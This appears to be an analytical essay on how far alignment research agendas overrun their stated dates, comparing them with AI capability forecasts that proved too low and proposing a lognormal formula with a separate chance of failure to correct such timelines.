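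His use of the outside view is more revealing. In 2021 he considered the objection that research on the theory of agents had been slow, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. He replied that MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions in slightly the wrong ways. He may have been right, but many planners have a reason like this for excluding the most similar past case, and he had no record of faster results from his own approach to support his.

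### Other stated dates

MIRI itself gave no completion date that anyone could check. In December 2020 it reported limited progress in the research directions it had begun in 2017, and said its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research. A study of overrun ratios would leave MIRI out because it had no deadline to miss, even though it gave up its main line of work.

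Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that the company's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic gave itself about 20 months if "by 2027" means the start of that year, or about 32 if it means the end. If it reached the goal in December 2027, the ratio of actual to planned time would be 1.6 on the first reading and 1.0 on the second. The phrase "most model problems" is even harder to check, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems to compare with the ones a tool finds.

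Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems. A funding programme's end date is when the money runs out, but the researchers may expect to succeed earlier, later or not at all.

Goals that alignment researchers met on time are harder to find. Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training, reported that it was on track to finish a project on evaluations by the end of March 2025, but the report predates the deadline and so does not show that Timaeus met it. The group had also reordered its work after it received only part of the funding it asked for and other projects opened up new possibilities. Teams probably meet many small goals, such as finishing a paper for a conference, but they rarely publish a forecast first.

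### Late, abandoned, redefined or not yet due

The table separates goals that are late from those that people gave up, changed or still have time to meet.

| Goal | Stated date | What has happened | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: core challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 | Team abandoned; date not yet due |
| Wentworth: algorithms for finding abstractions | Mid-2022 | Not ready by late 2022 | Late |
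| Wentworth: a workable paradigm | About the end of 2026 | He had largely lost hope of a field-wide one by the end of 2024 | Not quite due |
| Wentworth: the whole plan | About 2029 (private estimate) | He changed the target in 2022 | Redefined; not yet due |
| MIRI: research begun in 2017 | None | MIRI put policy and communication first | Abandoned |
| Anthropic: interpretability that detects most problems | 2027 | Research continues | Not yet due |
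| Timaeus: evaluations project | End of March 2025 | On track before the deadline | Unconfirmed |

Only one of these goals has both a date that has passed and a clear result. Wentworth had allowed about six months for the algorithms and did not have them after twelve, so the overrun ratio had reached 2 and was still rising. But he had hoped for the result as much as predicted it, and he had chosen to spend some of the time on other work, so this case does not justify doubling another agenda's timeline.

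The three entries for Wentworth's plan also depend on one person and one theory, so they count as much less than three independent cases.

The record could make researchers look more optimistic or more realistic than they are. Famous goals tend to be bold, and people remember when a company disbands the team behind one, which may exaggerate researchers' optimism. But some failed plans may be missing from the record, because a researcher who drops an idea after six months may never have published a date for it. People who review their own forecasts every year are also unusual, and may be more careful about forecasts than most. A reader of Wentworth's 2022 update remarked that such annual reflections had been sorely lacking.

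An alignment agenda can change or end long before it could be called late. OpenAI dissolved its team after ten months, Wentworth changed his target after a year, and MIRI was looking for new directions after three years. How often this happens is impossible to estimate from seven hand-picked goals, but a forecast for an agenda should include the chance that its researchers will stop or pursue something else.

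A funder could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. If it made 30 grants a year and asked each team for sealed P50 dates for results due within 12 months, it could have 28 resolved forecasts in about two years. Those forecasts would measure optimism about the next step, but errors about a whole agenda may be larger, because a team can finish every planned step on time and then discover that the problem needs many more steps.

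## How forecasters underpredicted AI capability progress

Research projects usually finish later than their teams predict, but AI systems have often reached benchmark scores earlier than forecasters predicted. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. If AI capabilities keep improving faster than forecast, adding years to an alignment agenda's timeline could seem like adjusting it in the wrong direction.

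### Two forecasting panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

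| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same general improvement in language models probably caused all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

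The participants underpredicted AI progress but overpredicted carbon capture. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone has to finance and build carbon capture plants, so predicting their output resembles predicting a project's schedule more closely than predicting a test score does.

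The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey wave from November and December 2025, which included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

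FRI cautions that the problem set changes over time, so later models may score lower on later sets. A reader also pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had so far solved five of them, while the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems between them. The experts' forecast was still too low, but with so few problems, solving a few more makes a large difference to the percentage.

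In another survey wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR defines length by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert thought the horizon at 80 percent success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

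### Mathematics

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a less pessimistic forecast, with the median expert giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

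In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems. If it is correct, it came 28 years before the researchers' median forecast. Todd (2026) notes in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that mathematicians have not yet validated the solution and may need several years to do so. He had estimated a 7 percent chance of such a result by December 2027.

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with checkable answers, rose just as quickly. Todd predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but the best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on that tier.

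Those two Tier 4 scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, corrected errors affecting 42 percent of the benchmark's problems across all tiers and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the July 2025 score would have been only about 9 percent on the rest, so the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

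Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also thought of progress as adding a steady number of points, when low scores tend to multiply. For example, a score that doubles every four months goes from 2 percent to 16 percent in a year. Someone who sees it rise from 2 to 4 percent and expects another 2 points every four months will predict only 8 percent.

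### Forecasts that were close or too high

People who already expected fast progress made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey of 421 people who made their forecasts around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
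| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too low on two others. They were too high only on SWE-bench Verified, which may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 82 of the 500 problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

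Ajeya Cotra, who came third in this survey, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. For 2026 she chose ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of completing during the year and five with about a 20 percent chance. In the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimates that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but in August no AI seemed to have come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests by itself.

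### The pace of AI 2027

The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an overrun ratio of about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65). At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent.

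The 65 percent figure depends on how the AI Futures Project combined its results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group preferred to average by category.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Kokotajlo used 75 percent, which gives an overrun ratio of 1.33. Part of the increase may come from a change in which predictions the group counted. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the group removed older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the least accurate.

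Progress slower than in the AI 2027 scenario is weak evidence that its authors were biased. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Even a perfect forecaster's median dates come too early half the time. Todd describes the scenario as the authors' most likely path, which would come earlier than their median.

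Later evidence suggests that AI progress may be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland, quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. He moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

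Lifland's model had predicted a superhuman programmer in December 2028, but he moved his forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown unknowns. In August, he said he was glad he had done so. If a superhuman researcher, which would also have to program well, arrives in 2027, that allowance will have moved his forecast in the wrong direction.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress on benchmarks does not show how soon AI will automate research. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that *AI 2027* overstated this length more than a hundredfold. Some gap was predictable, because specialists can do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the general programmers who were timed on them. He also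 cites economists who attribute much of the recent acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. AI can therefore beat benchmark forecasts by years and still be unreliable at ordinary research work.

### Deadlines that laboratories set themselves

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines in October 2025 of September 2026 for an AI that could assist with research at the level of an intern, and March 2028 for a stronger one that could work as a researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met the first deadline "according to our measurements", which makes the overrun ratio about 1.0.

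OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate or limit on help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek describes the intern as closer to a set of agents that take on limited pieces of a researcher's work. OpenAI may well have built what it had in mind, but it chose the definition and measured the results itself, so this is weaker evidence that it met its goal on time than a benchmark score from an outside organisation would be.

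Other company forecasts have been less accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. They included Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which was partly a forecast about his own company's products, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so the one-in-five success rate isn't typical.

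Anthropic has said it expects powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6 percent chance, using its own more precise definition.

Todd considers company leaders only slightly too optimistic, because events they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. But that is an overrun ratio of between 1 and 3, a range that includes nearly all the averages from the drug companies and weapons programs. The ratio is high partly because the forecasts were short, as with the small defense programs.

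Safety problems can also cause delays. After a security incident involving its agents in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

### Many teams chasing one score

One team can set a benchmark record early even when most of the teams pursuing it are late. Suppose ten laboratories each plan to reach a certain score in 12 months, but their actual times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 18 months and a σ of 0.6. A typical laboratory then takes 1.5 times as long as planned, and each has only a 25 percent chance of meeting its date.

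If the ten laboratories' times are independent, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one will reach the score within 12 months, and the first will typically do so in about seven. An outsider who believed the laboratories' plans would predict 12 months and be too pessimistic about the first result, even though most of the laboratories were too optimistic about their own. The record depends only on the fastest laboratory, so delays at the others do not postpone it as they would in a project with merge delay, which has to wait for the slowest team.

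Real laboratories use similar methods and hardware, so their completion times are not independent and the effect is smaller than this. The effect is even smaller for an alignment agenda that only one or two groups are pursuing. With two independent groups on the same schedule, the chance that at least one finishes within 12 months is 44 percent.

FRI's panels were predicting other people's scores, so they had no plan of their own to imagine going well. An alignment team, by contrast, predicts when it will finish its own work, often while applying for money to do it. Benchmarks also give laboratories a precise target to optimise, while an alignment agenda may have no agreed test of success. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

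### Faster research and less time

Fast AI progress could help alignment researchers finish sooner. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. However, it expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and computing power may become a tighter limit.

If AI doubles the speed of half the work in a five-year research agenda, that half takes 1.25 years instead of 2.5, and the total falls to 3.75 years. Even if AI did that half instantly, the other half would still take 2.5 years. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so an alignment team should measure its own speed-up before relying on one.

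Faster AI progress also leaves less time before researchers need the results. If the team expected AGI in six years, its original five-year plan left a year to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, AGI arrives in three years, but the agenda takes 3.75 years and finishes nine months too late. To finish six months before AGI, the team would need AI to double the speed of all its work, including tasks such as choosing questions and interpreting results.

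OpenAI warns against assuming that alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and says more capable systems can become harder to monitor. But one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks poor alignment may delay automated programming, which would give researchers more time.

Neither effect shows that the team's original five-year estimate was too long. AGI arriving in three years instead of six would bring the deadline forward without reducing the planned work. If AI tools cut the work to 3.75 years, the original estimate could still have been accurate, or even too low, for a team without them. Finding out whether the agenda's estimates tend to be too long or too short would require comparing them with how long its work took.

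## Calculating a correction for an alignment agenda's timeline

No alignment team appears to have published enough resolved forecasts to show how far its dates usually slip. Anyone correcting such a date has to use overrun ratios from other kinds of work and guess how likely the agenda is to succeed at all. A formula shows how much the result depends on each of these inputs, but it can't make them more accurate.

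### Preparing the stated date

1. Find out whether the date is a target, a promise, a conditional plan or a forecast.
2. Write down a result that would count as finishing.
3. Separate the engineering-like work from the open-ended work.
4. Choose an overrun ratio for each part.
5. Estimate separately the chance that the agenda ever succeeds.
6. Allow for faster research only if there is evidence of it.

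The overrun ratio must come from past dates of the same kind as the date being corrected. For example, a target should be corrected with the record of past targets. If a team gives three years as its P80 and its durations have the spread assumed below, its median is about 1.8 years, and a ratio based on median forecasts should be applied to the 1.8 years, not the three.

A test that the method could fail, if anyone can devise one, is a safer way to define finishing than expert agreement, because experts can agree on a wrong answer. OpenAI's Superalignment team used something like expert agreement. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of the ancient consensus that the Sun goes around the Earth.

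To illustrate the third and fourth steps, suppose a three-year agenda is planned as two years of open-ended research and one year of building evaluations. With assumed ratios of 2.0 and 1.3, the parts take 4 and 1.3 years, or 5.3 in total, for a combined ratio of about 1.8. This is approximate because medians of skewed durations don't add exactly.

### The formula

The chance of success by a deadline is

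p × Φ((ln(D/T) − ln(m) + ln(a)) / s)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Stated duration | 3 years |
| D | Time until the deadline, from the same start | 5 years |
| m | Median overrun ratio of similar work that succeeded | 1, 1.5 or 3 |
| s | Log-standard deviation of those ratios | 0.6 |
| a | Research speed-up compared with the conditions behind T and m | 1 (none) or 2 |
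| p | Chance of ever succeeding | 0.4 |
| Φ | Normal cumulative distribution, the share of a bell curve below a given point | – |

All the values are illustrative assumptions, not figures from a real agenda. An m of 1 leaves the stated date unchanged, 1.5 is close to the average in RAND's weapons data and Mansfield's prescription drug data, and 3 is close to the average in his over-the-counter drug data. Averages usually exceed medians, so using them for m may overcorrect a little. The p of 0.4 is not based on data.

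With m at 1.5, the agenda's median duration is 4.5 years if it succeeds, so a five-year deadline falls slightly after the median. The natural logarithm of 5/3 is 0.511, and the logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. The difference, 0.105, divided by 0.6 is about 0.18, and 57 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. Multiplying that 57 percent by 0.4 gives a 23 percent chance of success by the deadline.

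| Overrun ratio and speed-up | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, a = 1 | 8% | 32% | 64% |
| m = 1.5, a = 1 | 6% | 23% | 46% |
| m = 3, a = 1 | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| m = 1.5, a = 2 | 9% | 36% | 73% |

The choice of p matters at least as much as that of the overrun ratio. Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 cuts the chance of success to about a fifth of what it was, while lowering p from 0.8 to 0.1 cuts it to an eighth. Researchers can look up overrun ratios for some kinds of work, but they have no comparable record for p.

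When m is 1.5, the spread s has little effect because the deadline is close to the median. Raising s from 0.6 to 1 only lowers the answer from 23 to 22 percent. The spread matters much more when the team promises a completion date. With s at 0.6, the P80 is 1.5 × e^(0.84 × 0.6), or about 2.5 times the stated duration, an uplift of about 150 percent. The team would have to promise 7.5 years instead of 3, or more than 10 with s at 1. Both figures assume the agenda succeeds. Without that assumption there is no P80, or even a P50, because the chance of success never rises above 40 percent.

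The formula assumes that durations are lognormal. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) cites evidence that delays to individual project activities follow this distribution, and *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) uses it to model construction tasks. Neither paper covers research. Bernhardsson's software tasks had more extreme overruns than a lognormal distribution predicts, so the formula may underestimate the probability of very long delays.

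Medical statisticians use mixture cure models to combine a distribution of times to an event with a chance that the event never happens. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to Boag's 1949 study of cancer patients. Survival times were roughly lognormal among patients who died of the disease, but another group appeared to be permanently cured. When the model is applied to research, the event is success, and the "cured" are the agendas that never succeed.

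### Delay and failure need separate numbers

Combining delay and failure into one large multiplier can hide differences in the chance of later success. The three sets of assumptions below all give the same three-year agenda a 23 percent chance of success within five years, but they give different chances over longer periods.

| Assumptions | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
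| p = 0.4, m = 1.5 | 23% | 36% | 40% |
| p = 0.6, m = 2 | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| p = 1, m = 2.6 | 23% | 66% | 94% |

The last row applies one multiplier to everything, which implies that the agenda is almost certain to succeed if the team keeps going. A funder who believed this would keep paying for an idea that may be wrong. In the first row, an agenda that has not succeeded by year 10 has only about a 6 percent chance of ever succeeding.

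Five years of data would hardly help a funder choose between the first two rows. Maller and colleagues explain that follow-up has to last long enough to observe the event in even the slowest cases that will ever have it. Until then, a funder can't use the data to tell agendas that will succeed late from those that will never succeed.

Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* quotes Kahneman and Tversky's own account of the curriculum project, in which the expert recalls that most teams never completed a textbook and that those who did took five to nine years, with a median of seven. For a team expecting to take two years, that gives an m of 3.5 and a p below one half. Multiplying the two years by 3.5 would still have left out the most likely outcome, which was never finishing.

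### When faster research counts

A speed-up of 2 means all the work goes twice as fast. If AI doubles the speed of only half the work, the overall speed-up a is 1.33, and the chance of success in the example rises from 23 percent to 30 percent instead of to 36 percent.

The formula depends on the overrun ratio m divided by the speed-up a, so an exaggerated speed-up can cancel a well-founded correction. A team with an overrun ratio of 3 that wrongly claims a speed-up of 2 will get the same answer as a team with a ratio of 1.5 and no speed-up. METR's first trial is a good reason to ask for a measurement of a, which rising benchmark scores don't provide.

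The speed-up should be 1 if the team already assumed AI help when it chose T, or if the overrun ratios come from recent projects that used the same tools. In either case, a higher value would count the help twice.

Hiring more people may also shorten the timeline less than expected. One researcher imagined an alignment problem that needs 1,000 person-years, of which 900 can be split among many people. The other 100 consist of four pieces, each requiring 25 years of sequential work. However many people join, the work takes at least 25 years. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a team should apply a speed-up only to the work that gets faster.

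### Choosing the deadline

The deadline is often the arrival of AGI, whose date is uncertain. The right approach is to calculate the chance of success for each possible date and then average the results. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 3 or 10 years. With m at 1.5 and p at 0.4, the chance of success is 10 percent in the first case and 36 percent in the second, or 23 percent on average. Using the average arrival time of 6.5 years would give 29 percent, which is too high.

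*When you plan according to your AI timelines, should you put...*, a forum post, estimates that in more than 80 percent of futures where alignment eventually succeeds, people will have gained over five extra years, either by agreeing to delay building AGI or by using a limited AI to help slow things down. A researcher deciding what to work on can reasonably give such futures more weight, because her work is most likely to make a difference in them.

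Using the same weighting in the formula would be a mistake, because the weighting is conditional on the agenda succeeding in time, and the formula is meant to estimate the chance of that. In the example, if the agenda succeeds in time, there is a 78 percent chance that AGI took 10 years. Using that 78 percent in the formula would raise the calculated chance of success from 23 to 31 percent.

The AI Futures Project assumes in its August 2026 forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Pauses like OpenAI's would move the deadline later, so someone using those forecasts for D should allow for pauses separately.

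Some people lengthen AI forecasts by a standard amount because projects usually run late. If someone multiplies both D and T by 1.5, the two corrections cancel and the chance of success stays at 32 percent. AI results have often arrived earlier than forecasters expected, so the record of late projects is a poor reason to increase D.

### Corrections people have proposed

A 2021 forum post halves the time available for alignment research. Its author assumes a 10 percent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a huge scale, within 15 years. He reserves the last five years for putting a solution into practice, which leaves ten to find one. To allow for the planning fallacy, he plans to find one in five.

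This amounts to an overrun ratio of 2. The post offers no data for that ratio and says the numbers are mainly for ease of demonstration, but it is within the range of the industrial records. With m at 1.5 and s at 0.6, a five-year plan has a 68 percent chance of finishing within ten years, provided it succeeds at all. Raising m to 3 lowers the chance to 25 percent. With m at 1.5, the team would need a plan of about four years to have an 80 percent chance.

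The post's main weakness is that it corrects the time estimate for research but not the five years for implementation, even though engineering records are most useful for implementation. It also doesn't account for the possibility of failure. A commenter objected that researchers would want to test a solution on more capable AI, which might not exist until after the planned finish. A multiplier doesn't capture that wait, because working faster would not shorten it.

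Wentworth's allowances imply similar ratios of at least 1.5 to 2 for the emergency solution in *The Plan* and up to 1.25 to 1.9 for the whole plan. Part of the extra time for the emergency solution covers safety margins and some iteration, so only some of it corrects for optimism. He based the allowances on judgment and has no record of finished agendas to check them against.

His stated odds also combine the probability that the agenda works at all, p, with the probability that it is on time if it works. A "better than 50/50 chance of working in time" could mean a p of 0.5 with no risk of being late, or a p of 0.9 with a 56 percent chance of being on time. A reader who multiplies those odds by her own p counts the risk of failure twice.

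The Treasury's 54 percent figure for equipment and development projects at least comes from completed projects, though Mott MacDonald warned against applying it directly to research. The resulting multiplier of 1.54 is close to the other proposals, but this only weakly supports any of them.

### Avoiding a second correction

Suppose a team privately expects to need two years, multiplies that by its usual overrun factor of 1.5, and publishes a date three years away. An outsider who applies the factor again will calculate a 23 percent chance of success by year 5, but the team's record implies 32 percent.

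In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution of Previous Estimation Accuracy*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest separating the bias in past estimates from their spread. If a new estimate is already unbiased, the forecaster can set the bias to zero and keep the spread, which in the formula means setting m to 1 and leaving s at 0.6. The team's three-year estimate then becomes its P50, but its P80 is still about five years, because removing bias doesn't make research more predictable.

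If it is unclear whether a team's timeline already allows for overruns, it is best to ask the team. Failing that, a reader can report the result for each case.

### Replacing borrowed ratios with a team's own

A team can start measuring its own m within a year or two. Before each milestone, it writes down a P50 duration and the result that would count as finishing, and afterward it records what happened. In this invented example, a team has planned three years of work and completed six milestones, one after another.

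| Milestone | Forecast (months) | Actual (months) | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a test model | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Reproduce an earlier result | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Run the first experiment | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Write an automatic scorer | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Repeat on a larger model | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Explain a failed case | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **23** | **2.1** |

Averaging the logarithms of the six ratios gives a typical ratio of 2.04. Six milestones are too few to rely on alone, so the team combines this ratio with the borrowed 1.5. Assuming that typical ratios vary between teams with a log-standard deviation of 0.4, the team gives its own record a weight of 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²/6), or 73 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the two ratios with that weighting gives an m of about 1.9.

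The team has 25 planned months of work left and 37 months until the five-year deadline. With p still at 0.4, its chance of success is 20 percent using the borrowed ratio and 14 percent using its updated ratio. The milestones may also change p. An experiment that finishes on time but shows that the central idea fails would improve m and greatly lower p, so the log should record results as well as dates. It should also include abandoned and unfinished milestones.

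The team should calculate the correction rather than just remind itself of past overruns. Jørgensen and Moløkken asked nine teams at a Norwegian software company to recall how far similar projects had overrun before they set a maximum for a new one. Only three set a maximum close to what their recalled figures implied. One team recalled that 45 percent of similar projects had more than doubled their estimates, yet was "almost sure" the new project would exceed its estimate by no more than 20 percent. On average, the nine teams' maximums were no higher than those of ten teams that had not been asked to recall anything.

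Even a short record of past errors can help in setting ranges. Jørgensen and Sjøberg had 13 software professionals give effort ranges they were 90 percent sure of, and these contained the actual effort 68 percent of the time. Ranges calculated from each person's previous five to nine errors contained the actual effort 82 percent of the time. They were also about twice as wide, which may be why people don't offer such ranges themselves.

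A short record is less useful for estimating the shape of the distribution. In *Probabilistic estimation of software project duration* (2016), the best-fitting curve for one activity changed from a logistic to a normal distribution when new projects brought the total to 11. A team with six milestones would do better to keep the assumed s of 0.6. The same paper limits its database to typical projects, but a research team should keep atypical milestones in its record, since its next one may well be atypical too.

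The milestones also need to be large enough to include tasks the team didn't foresee. Shape of Code's *over under estimation factor for most estimates* (2022) examines 8,252 software tasks that each took at most a few hours. Developers underestimated 30 percent of them, overestimated 33 percent and got the rest exactly right. A research team could have an equally balanced record on small tasks and still finish years late, because that record leaves out the tasks it never thought of.

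Joel on Software's *Evidence Based Scheduling* (2007) describes a more automated version for programmers. They split work into tasks of at most 16 hours, and a computer simulates 100 possible futures by dividing each estimate by a randomly chosen past ratio of estimated to actual time. New estimators get an invented history of widely varying ratios until they have finished about six tasks. The article reports extremely reliable schedules but gives no data, and its author was selling software that used the method. Drawing a separate ratio for each task also treats delays as independent, so the range of completion dates will be too narrow if one bad assumption slows everything.

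His advice to recalculate the finish date regularly would suit research well. He warns that if the date moves later by more than one day per day, the team is adding work faster than it completes it. ITER came close to that limit, since its first operation was scheduled for about ten years away in both 2006 and 2024.
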